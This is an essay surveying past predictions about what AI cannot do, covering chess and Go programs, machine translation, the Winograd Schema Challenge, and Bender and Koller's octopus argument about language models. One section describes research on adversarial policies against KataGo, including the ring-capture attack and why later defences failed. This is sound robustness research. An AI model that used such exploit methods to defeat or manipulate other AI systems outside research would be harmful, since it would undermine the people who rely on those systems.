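The reporter who wrote the 1997 article asked Hut for his reaction to Lee's defeat. In the follow-up, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, Hut replied, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction". The reporter had written in 1997 that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing", but in 2016 he wrote that this no longer seemed so true. That could be another case of the AI effect, but he had a specific reason, which was that AlphaGo had needed a database of millions of human moves and a large team of engineers, and could do only one thing.

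Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, made the criticism more precise in the same article. She said AlphaGo could not generalize beyond Go boards, "even to games similar to Go but with different rules", and that it needed millions of examples to learn patterns that people seem to learn from a few.

### Learning without human games

The following year, DeepMind answered the objection about human games with AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules and played against itself. After three days of training, it beat the original AlphaGo 100–0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

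*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes how AlphaGo Zero generates its own training examples. At first, its network's predictions of good moves and likely winners are random. But a search guided by those predictions chooses somewhat better moves than the network would alone, because the search also looks ahead. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and who won. The improved network guides a better search, which produces better training examples.

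Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used a version called AlphaZero for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. For each position, AlphaZero's network produces a vector **p** of move probabilities and a value v. Training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or 1) and **π** contains the search's probabilities for each move. The first term penalizes bad predictions of the result, and the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from the search's. The last term discourages large values of the network's parameters θ. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, after four hours of training. That took 5,000 specialized processors to generate games and another 64 to train the network. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero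 won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish and 126 million for Deep Blue. It did much more computation on each position and searched far more selectively than Stockfish. Silver and colleagues call this selective search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". Fast search remained competitive. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. By then, however, Stockfish was also using a small neural network to evaluate positions.

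AlphaZero was also a partial answer to Mitchell's criticism. Its method generalized, since nearly the same settings worked for all three games, but DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game. Her complaint about the number of examples still applied, because training took 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions in each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions in all.

### Chess without search

AlphaZero searched before every move, so a critic could still call it a search program. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues removed the search from play in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15.3 billion examples. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, the program uses the network to rate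 each legal move and chooses the highest-rated one. It does not generate the opponent's replies.

This program reached a rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess in blitz, a fast form of chess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It also found the complete solution to 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. It could not have done this by memorizing positions, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

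Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups of opponents may not be comparable, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. People also tend to resign lost positions, whereas programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing games. If many moves seemed certain to win, it could drift between plans. The researchers therefore used Stockfish as a check when the network's top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99 per cent. If Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's choice among the five. The network also was not given the earlier moves of the game, so it could not plan to avoid a draw by repetition.

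More importantly, the network learned from evaluations that Stockfish had produced by searching. Ruoss and colleagues estimate that the labelling would have taken a single processor 8,864 days, and their network still did not match Stockfish. Search remains useful for both training and playing. In their tournament, AlphaZero had a rating of 2470 with a modest amount of search and 1777 with its policy network alone.

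Other networks have done better without search. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the Leela team's network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) outperforms theirs at a similar size, with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes another Leela network, BT4, as playing at grandmaster level with its policy network alone. BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, but five games is a small sample and the opponent was well below grandmaster level.

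Each network does a fixed amount of computation and never goes through a list of continuations as Deep Blue did, so "mere search" is not an accurate description of how these programs choose a move. Ruoss and colleagues mention that the networks may have learned to look ahead internally to some extent, and their networks did improve with more layers, up to about 16. A critic could call the process "mere pattern recognition" instead. That would be more accurate, but we could not judge from that description how well the program plays.

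### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Sceptics have much better evidence from KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. Their attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network while searching for a move, but it could not inspect the network's parameters.

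The first attacker exploited the rules by inducing KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained a second attacker. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's value network usually put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

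The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations, or "visits", per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games against it at 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour for each move on a high-end home computer. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs.

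People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

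KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used just 32 visits. But after more training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New attackers beat all of them:

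| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. For example, another attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources. But new variants kept working, though a person would find them only slightly different and no harder to stop. These appear to be the latest published tests of such defences, so it is unclear how vulnerable the best Go programs are in 2026.

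This is good evidence that KataGo lacks functional understanding of one part of Go. It had learned to handle particular examples of the ring attack, but it failed on altered versions that would not trouble an amateur. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that tries to exploit its weaknesses, so it may never learn about them.

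But nobody found this weakness by starting from the general claim that machines do not understand Go. Most people who made that claim wrongly expected programs to lose to good players in ordinary games. Many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo after it came out in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses until their team trained a program to look for them. For the ring attack, that training took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

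KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. A single rating cannot represent results like these, because it puts all players in one order from weakest to strongest. Ratings measure average strength against the opponents a program usually meets. We can predict from KataGo's rating that a professional who plays an ordinary game will lose, but not what will happen if the opponent has studied the ring attack.

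## Translation and pronouns: tasks said to require understanding

Most people don't play chess or Go well, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. But almost everyone can follow a simple story and work out who "she" is. Ordinary language therefore seemed a better source of tasks that a machine could not do without understanding. Critics proposed two in particular: translating as well as a professional, and working out what a pronoun refers to.

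### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation, gave a short passage in which a boy called Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The passage includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." The word "pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children to play in, and most languages have a different word for each. Anyone who knows English picks the playpen without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose the right meaning.

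Bar-Hillel explained that readers know roughly how big these things are, so they know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Neither the passage nor a dictionary contains this information. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that one could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring their own knowledge to the text. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen."

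Colleagues usually asked Bar-Hillel why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which was "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel admitted that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so in the right circumstances.

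He also warned against measuring progress by the number of possibilities a program had eliminated. Cutting the possible renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty still leaves four words with three possible translations each (3⁴ = 81), and he expected those four to take far more effort than all the others.

This is a better argument than Geoffrey Jefferson's remark about sonnets, because it identifies what the machine lacks and which sentences it will therefore get wrong. Like Dreyfus on chess, Bar-Hillel was inconsistent about how strong the limit was. He ruled out fully automatic high-quality translation for "the foreseeable future", but also wrote that a few per cent of the problem was "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". He conceded that a whole article might contain no sentence like the one about the pen, but argued that as long as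 such sentences sometimes occurred, a service promising professional quality would need a human editor. He wanted researchers to build partly automatic systems instead of waiting for perfect ones. Masterman (1959), who had already seen the example, responded by defending the lower target of fully automatic, "reasonably idiomatic" translation.

The claim about imaginable programs was wrong. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, accept that large language models can tell what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large". That sentence depends on the same kind of fact about sizes and containers as Bar-Hillel's example. The models learned from hundreds of billions of words of text, not from an encyclopedia written for them. Bar-Hillel was right that a program can't learn how big a playpen is from the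 passage about Little John, but he did not consider that it might learn such things from other passages.

### Hofstadter on Google Translate

His practical forecast lasted much longer. In January 2018 Douglas Hofstadter, who had by then given up his claim that chess requires thought, criticized Google's translation program in his *Atlantic* essay *The Shallowness of Google Translate*. The subtitle, as reproduced in Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), called the program "a long way from real understanding".

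New Savanna's *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) quotes Hofstadter's first test, about a couple who own two of everything: "There's his car and her car, his towels and her towels". French possessives agree with the thing owned, so "his car" and "her car" both become "sa voiture". A literal translation gives "sa voiture et sa voiture", which makes no sense. A translator who pictures the couple will notice the lost contrast and can restore it by adding "à lui" and "à elle".

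Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation* reprints Hofstadter's description of how he translates. He reads the original until its ideas "slosh back and forth" in his mind, then looks for a natural way to talk about that kind of situation in the other language. Good translators may work this way, but a program might translate differently, just as Deep Blue played chess differently from human players.

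Hofstadter was right about the program he tested. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), a blog post that disputes his general view of AI, agrees that Google Translate did not usually match even good human translators, although the blogger used it all the time. Hofstadter's standard was high. He tested the program on a passage by the Chinese writer Yang Jiang and translated the passage himself for comparison. Teach You Backwards' *South Study Walking* reprints his explanation that native speakers had checked his translation. Still, Bar-Hillel had also been talking about professional quality, and 58 years later machines had not reached it.

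The essay is a much weaker guide to what later programs would do. Longreads' *Translation Is Messy* (2018) said in its headline that Google Translate "will never be very good at it", but the essay's own subtitle only describes the program as it was then.

Researchers have since built reusable sets of test sentences for translation systems. Kocijan and colleagues describe one from 2021 that includes "The gardener used the shovel more than the rake because it was poorly made". The German word for "shovel" is feminine and the word for "rake" is masculine, so the translator has to work out that the rake was poorly made to choose "er" over "sie" for "it". The translation systems of the time did badly on such sentences and chose the masculine too often. A 2019 set has sentences like "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure", where the German translation needs the word for a female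 doctor. Systems often chose the gender by stereotype instead. These results are too old to show how well current language models translate, but they identify a specific weakness to check for.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The sentence about the rake belongs to a type that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as a replacement for Turing's imitation game. He thought that conversation gave programs too many chances to dodge questions with jokes and canned remarks. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), set out the test in full. Each problem comes from a pair of sentences like this:

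- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence, "it" refers to the trophy, and in the second, to the suitcase. The pair is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who used a similar example in 1972. The test gives a program only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, to identify what the pronoun refers to.

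The pairing makes simple tricks useless. A program that always picks the first noun, or relies on any other clue that both sentences share, will get one sentence right and the other wrong, so it will score 50 per cent. On a 50-question test, a program that guessed at random would get 45 or more right about once in 475 million attempts.

The word that changes could still reveal the answer. Levesque and colleagues therefore excluded pairs like "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" and "because they were carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant. They also rejected "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, and replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They wanted the problems to be "Google-proof", so that a large collection of English text would not help much.

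Their strong claim was that anything that passed was very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". Their weaker claim was that it was doing something that shows thinking when people do it. They thought Searle's Chinese room was no objection, because a system that behaved in such complex ways without understanding would probably not fit in the universe. That may be true of a system that can hold any conversation, but it is much less plausible for one that only has to choose between two nouns.

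They also believed the most likely way to pass was to write down commonsense knowledge in a formal language and give the program procedures for reasoning with it. They would accept statistical methods if those worked better ("so be it"), but they didn't think the success of such methods would extend to reasoning this deep.

### From guessing to 90 per cent

The only competition took place in July 2016. The software company Nuance offered $25,000 to any program that scored at least 90 per cent in each of two rounds and came within 5 points of human performance. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) had tested the problems on 21 people, whose answers matched the intended ones 91 per cent of the time (*Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*).

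The first round used 60 pronoun problems, mostly from published writing. In one, a donkey "wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, and it did". Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the best of the six programs scored 58 per cent, after faulty punctuation in the input was corrected. IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* reports that random answers would have scored 44 per cent. No program qualified for the second round, which would have used true Winograd schemas, so it was never held.

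Within about three years, programs were close to human performance on the schemas themselves. Kocijan and colleagues list these results for the standard set of 273 problems:

| System | Extra training on similar problems | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Custom language models, 2018 | No | 63.7% |
| GPT-2, 2019 | No | 70.7% |
| BERT, May 2019 | Yes | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, November 2019 | Yes | 90.1% |
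| GPT-3, 2020 | No | 88.3% |

People score between 92 and 97 per cent in most studies. All the programs in the table are language models. The first result comes from a very simple method, which replaces "it" with each candidate and checks whether the model gives a higher probability to the sentence in which the trophy is too big or the one in which the suitcase is. Nobody gives the model any rules about space or containers.

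The problems had been on the web for years, so their presence in training data may have raised some of these scores. But in June 2019 a language model scored 89 per cent on another version of the test, which used problems from an unpublished collection. A system that always gave the most common answer would have scored about 65 per cent on that version.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) produced the 90.1 per cent result in *WinoGrande* and also gave reasons to distrust it. Earlier researchers had found that word associations give away the answers to about 13.5 per cent of the original problems. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees. But these problems can't explain the whole score, because a program that solved all of them and guessed the rest would get only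 about 57 per cent.

Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that people also write subtler cues into problems without noticing. They paid online workers to write 77,000 new questions and kept the 53,000 that other workers found clear. They used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers, and trained 64 very simple classifiers to predict the answers from those numbers. A question became a candidate for removal if at least three-quarters of the classifiers' predictions for it were right. The researchers removed the candidates with the highest share of right predictions, retrained the classifiers and repeated the process.

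In one discarded question, a monkey loves playing with some balls and ignores some blocks "because he found them exciting", and the program has to identify which toys "them" refers to. Loving something and finding it exciting are both positive, so a program can choose the balls by matching the two, without using any information about monkeys or toys.

On the remaining questions, the best model scored 79.1 per cent and people scored 94. The model needed about 41,000 training questions to reach that score, and with 800 it scored only 59 per cent. This is good evidence that the models were less capable than their high scores on the older tests suggested.

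The gap didn't last. By 2021 another language model had reached about 91 per cent, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5 per cent for GPT-4, which was given only a few examples first. But Kocijan and colleagues found that many WinoGrande questions were flawed too. In one, the reader must decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, though the sentence has already mentioned "round tables" and "square tablecloths".

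### What passing showed

Before anyone had passed, Charles Ortiz, one of the organizers of the 2016 competition, told IEEE Spectrum that a convincing win would demonstrate "a significant amount of commonsense knowledge". Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped design the test, no longer believed this when they co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The paper says it was a mistake to assume that resolving pronouns requires commonsense knowledge and the ability to reason with it. They had better grounds than the critics who discounted chess after Deep Blue won, because language models still made nonsensical mistakes elsewhere, and models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the correct explanation for the choice.

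Alternatively, the models may have acquired some of the understanding that the test was meant to detect. Kocijan and colleagues partly allow for this. They suggest that a model might "know" that small objects fit better in large containers when it resolves a pronoun, but be unable to use that fact for anything else.

The 2012 forecast was wrong whether or not resolving pronouns requires understanding. If it doesn't, a lack of understanding was no reason to expect statistical programs to do badly. If it requires some, those programs got it from text, which the designers thought was the less likely route. Bar-Hillel's claim about the pen has the same problem. A program that picks the playpen has either used word patterns, in which case readers' knowledge of sizes wasn't necessary, or learned the sizes, in which case the knowledge could be supplied.

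A critic can also reply that the tests were flawed, so a high score doesn't show that a program can resolve pronouns in general. WinoGrande makes this a serious objection. But if the critic is right, the results don't test the forecast, so they don't support it either.

Hofstadter predicted the outcome better than the challenge's designers did. In February 2011 he warned Davis in an email that engineers would find "clever tricks" that solved it with high accuracy "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". He was as sceptical of machine understanding as anyone, but this time he did not assume that the task required it. Ed Hovy, another researcher, said that year that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built one of the first systems to do much better than chance. Hofstadter was less accurate about the method.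 He expected tricks designed for this one kind of sentence, but GPT-3 scored 88 per cent without special training on the task.

Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can test common sense. They would prefer to question a system at length about a long document, or give it a new task with spoken or written instructions. The fact about containers that settles the trophy sentence also matters for following a story about packing, planning how to load a van, or programming a robot to load it. A system that could use the fact in all these cases would have functional understanding of containers, even if it had no experiences.

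## Language models trained on text alone: the octopus test

The models that defeated the Winograd Schema Challenge had learned from text, and some critics thought text was the wrong thing to learn from. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known version of this argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) in 2020. They objected to researchers who wrote that models such as BERT and GPT-2 "understand" or "comprehend" language, and argued that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

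### Form, intent and meaning

By form, Bender and Koller meant anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. People use these forms for a purpose, which they called communicative intent. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants a real window open. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, then meaning is the relation

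M ⊆ E × I

which contains each pair (e, i) where people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand an expression is to get from e to i.

To work out what a speaker means, a listener needs to know the expression's standing meaning, which is the same wherever people use it, and also needs to know about the situation and the speaker. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a pose with one hand inside the coat. Millière and Buckner connect this to an older philosophical distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. Bender and Koller held that a system can learn neither kind of meaning from text alone, because even standing meanings connect words to things outside language.

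*Linguistic semantics and NLP*, Bender's University of Washington slides for a May 2020 class, reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that a machine-learning system can't learn information that isn't in its training data. The second is that text contains no information about meaning, and only seems to because we already know the language when we read it. If both are true, no amount of text will teach a model meaning. Most of the later dispute is about the second premise.

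Bender and Koller also cited evidence about how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it, and infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when they heard them from a person in the room but not from a recording. Bender and Koller concluded that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form either. But machines might learn differently from children.

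### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus called O taps the cable. O is extremely intelligent and good at finding statistical patterns, but he knows no English and can't see the islands. In time he learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

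O may do well at small talk, which only has to be coherent. But suppose A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so he can't build the catapult and try it. He replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in reply to similar messages. A might be satisfied with this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.

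Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller thought O would fail here, because the task requires connecting words to real things, as well as reasoning and thinking creatively.

Bender and Koller then tried GPT-2 in the octopus's place. When they described the bear and the sticks and asked what to do, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also wrote a longer prompt, in which a survivalist is about to give advice, and printed the first five continuations. One recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. Another suggested strapping the sticks to your chest. They then gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". In five attempts, it answered seven, six, ten and five, and gave no number once. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

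### A thesis and a prediction

Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), an essay on the debate that followed, separates a conceptual thesis from a behavioural one. The conceptual thesis, which no performance could refute, is that O has not learned meaning, because meaning is a relation to communicative intents and O has only had access to forms. During the online discussion of the paper, Bender said that the story was meant to show what was missing from O's input, rather than to settle when O could fool A.

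Bender and Koller's behavioural claim is that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They risked being proved wrong by a system's performance, which Searle had avoided by stipulating that the Chinese room gives perfect answers. But as Michael points out, their claim is very weak. It requires only that the system would fail some test, so a model could pass a thousand tests without refuting it.

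The paper's discussion of translation shows that the conceptual thesis predicts little. Researchers had begun to train translation systems on separate text in two languages, with no translated sentences to connect them. Bender and Koller admitted that if these systems became as accurate as ones trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggested it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Hofstadter had argued the same way about chess after Deep Blue's success, but Bender and Koller made the argument before the result was known. Their position is consistent, but it means that the claim that a model has not learned meaning does not imply that it will translate badly.

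### What GPT-3 did

GPT-3, a much larger model also trained on text alone, came out the same year. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave it several of Bender and Koller's prompts. It got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about the bear.

The arithmetic result refutes Bender and Koller's claim that no pure language model could solve this particular problem. GPT-3 could have memorized that three plus five equals eight, so its right answer doesn't show that it could do arithmetic in general. But they set no condition on how a model solved the problem.

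The bear prompt is a harder case. Michael suspected GPT-3 was roughly recalling park-service advice, whereas the story was about coping with a situation new to both speakers. He also thought an assistant that needed such careful prompting was not much help. But the prompt has no single right answer, since the usual advice depends on the species of bear. Nobody seems to have published a careful rerun of these prompts on later text-only models.

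GPT-2's failures were not good evidence either. Michael points out that a base model like GPT-2 only continues text, and "'Three plus five equals seven,' he replied" is a plausible line of fiction. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the answer had to be true. He gives a similar example with BERT, whose top guesses for the missing word in "A robin is not a ___" were "robin" and "bird". People also write about unusual things more than obvious ones, which is why "black sheep" is a common phrase. A wrong answer might therefore mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or just that the prompt did not elicit it.

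The octopus story also makes failure seem more likely than the argument alone does. O has heard two people chat, while GPT-3 learned from vastly more text. Bender and Koller replied that quantity is irrelevant because people constantly form new intents, so O would have to memorize infinitely many messages and replies. This assumes that O can only memorize, but he wouldn't need an infinite list if he could generalize from the messages he has seen.

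### How much about the world is in text

Michael extends the story to show what O might learn underwater. Suppose O has worked out from the messages how every colour word ranks from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of the words refer to. He then comes ashore, and A shows him examples of light, dark, warm and so on. O can now pick out lavender, even though nobody has shown him anything called lavender. Michael asks when O learned the meaning of the word, and can only answer "partly underwater, and partly on land".

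Bender accepted part of this. She said that a learner who gets a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle learn a lot by combining it with the patterns in language, though she did not say that such systems existed. This concession matters because it changes the question from whether text can teach meaning to how much a learner needs besides text.

Models trained on text do learn some of the structure that O would need. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that language models arrange colours much as models of human colour perception do, with similar representations for colours that look alike to people. Patel and Pavlick (2022) reported similar results for colours and directions. Liétard and colleagues (2021) found that larger models' representations of place names better match the places' positions on a map.

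These findings do not show that a model could point to lavender. Bender and Koller had accepted that models learn "some reflection of meaning", and they could say the same about colours. But if text contained no information about what colour words refer to, the two arrangements should match only by chance.

This bears on another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a model learns from English text and many photos, with nothing connecting the two. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many dogs are jumping. They called this test "ridiculous" and unfair, and said the interesting part was why it was impossible. But if the structure a model learns from text is similar enough to the structure it learns from photos, someone could in principle match the two without captions. The translation researchers had already done something similar with two languages. Whether the match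 is close enough for whole sentences about pictures is an empirical question.

### What a perfect learner could get from assertions

Bender and Koller also imagined training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub and then asking it to run one. They said it could not, because a model cannot learn from code alone how to execute it. Colleagues pointed out that the programs on GitHub include unit tests, in which programmers assert what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that a learner would need help from its developers to recognize these tests, and would then have partial grounding, a connection to something outside the text. Michael disagreed, arguing that a model that predicts the next piece of text will often reach the middle of an assertion and must work out what the function returns to complete it correctly.

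In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a perfect learner could learn from assertions. The learner can check any number of times whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and must then give each expression a representation. It has "emulated" the language if a second program, which can't make any such checks, can always tell from two representations and the context whether the expressions have the same value.

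The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. To represent an expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, then uses that string's position as the representation. "2+6" and "5+3" have the same value, so the search stops at the same string and gives them the same number.

The method can fail when an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages with a constant M, which may be any whole number or infinity. Each program contains a function that returns whether a number n is less than M, and n varies between programs. The learner can test whether the function returns "true" when n is 10, or a million. If the result is always "true", M may be infinite or just larger than every number tested. No finite number of tests can distinguish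 these cases, so the learner cannot produce a representation that is guaranteed to work for every n.

This limit is real, but we can't infer much from it about what language models will fail to do. A human programmer who could ask only these questions would be stuck too, and a learner that had tried a billion would be right about every smaller number. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, although they expect its complexity to make it harder than code. They also show that for some languages, assertions alone are enough to work out which expressions mean the same thing. Bender and Koller could call assertions a kind of grounding, but then ordinary text files already contain some grounding.

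### LeCun's table

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar prediction without relying on a theory of meaning. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that babies learn how the world works largely by watching it, and that this may be the basis of common sense. He thought people overrate the importance of language, and that no machine yet had as much common sense as a house cat. He called learning by filling in missing information "our best shot" at human-level intelligence, but he wanted machines to do this with video as well as text.

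LeCun's best-known example was that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He thought that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. Bar-Hillel had made a similar point, but about one short passage rather than all the text in the world.

Chatbots now answer the question correctly, but that is weak evidence on its own, because LeCun's example and discussions of it have been on the web since 2022, and nobody seems to have published a careful test of the question on a text-only model. GPT-3's success on the Winograd schemas is better evidence, because it came two years before LeCun gave his example and some of the schemas, like the one about the trophy, depend on everyday physical facts.

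LeCun probably assumed, wrongly, that a model can learn a fact from text only if it is stated somewhere. People write about carrying a tray of drinks into the garden and drinking them there, without mentioning that the drinks moved with the tray. Representing that fact would help a model predict such stories. LeCun may still be right that video is a much more efficient way to learn about physical objects, but the table example doesn't test that.

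### Models that learn from more than text

By 2026 few leading systems fit Bender and Koller's description of a model trained on text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) often uses "LLM" for models that process images, code and commands to other software as well as ordinary language. Developers also train models on people's ratings and the results of automatic checks.

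Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. They said their argument did not apply to systems also trained on, for example, reading-comprehension questions, and they accepted that a system might learn meaning from text combined with photos or interaction. Current systems get training beyond string prediction, so their success can't refute the thesis, and the thesis gives no grounds to predict that they will fail. Anyone who uses the octopus test against current systems also needs to argue that the additional training doesn't supply what O was missing.

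The additional training can be fairly small. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, notes that the public ignored GPT-3 but was amazed by ChatGPT, a version with further training. In his preliminary tests, models that had only learned to predict text struggled when asked to produce sentences that were truly meaningless or ungrammatical. After further training on a small dataset with no examples of grammatical judgements, they seemed able to separate the two. This is what we would expect if the models had already learned a great deal from text and needed only a little help to use it. But the tests covered only grammar and nonsense, so they don't show whether a model knows what "coconut" refers to.

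### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper. They used it for a system that joins pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning ("stochastic" means involving chance). The paper was largely about the harms of ever larger language models, such as the energy that training uses and the prejudices in text from the web. It also warned that readers would treat a model's fluent output as if somebody had meant it. That warning makes most sense if the output is convincing, so the phrase did not originally imply that the output would be bad.

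Other writers soon used "stochastic parrot" as a judgement of quality. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, wrote that the best models of the time kept lapsing into a kind of incoherence that suggested they were "merely" stochastic parrots. Used this way, the phrase does suggest that the incoherence will continue, but Potts and colleagues didn't predict that. They concluded that scepticism about future models might be premature. In 2024 Millière and Buckner wrote that language models almost never produce sentences that are hard to understand.

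Bender has kept her position. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and Alex Hanna write that language models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent" (quoted by Lupyan). On this view, readers supply the meaning, as A did for the octopus.

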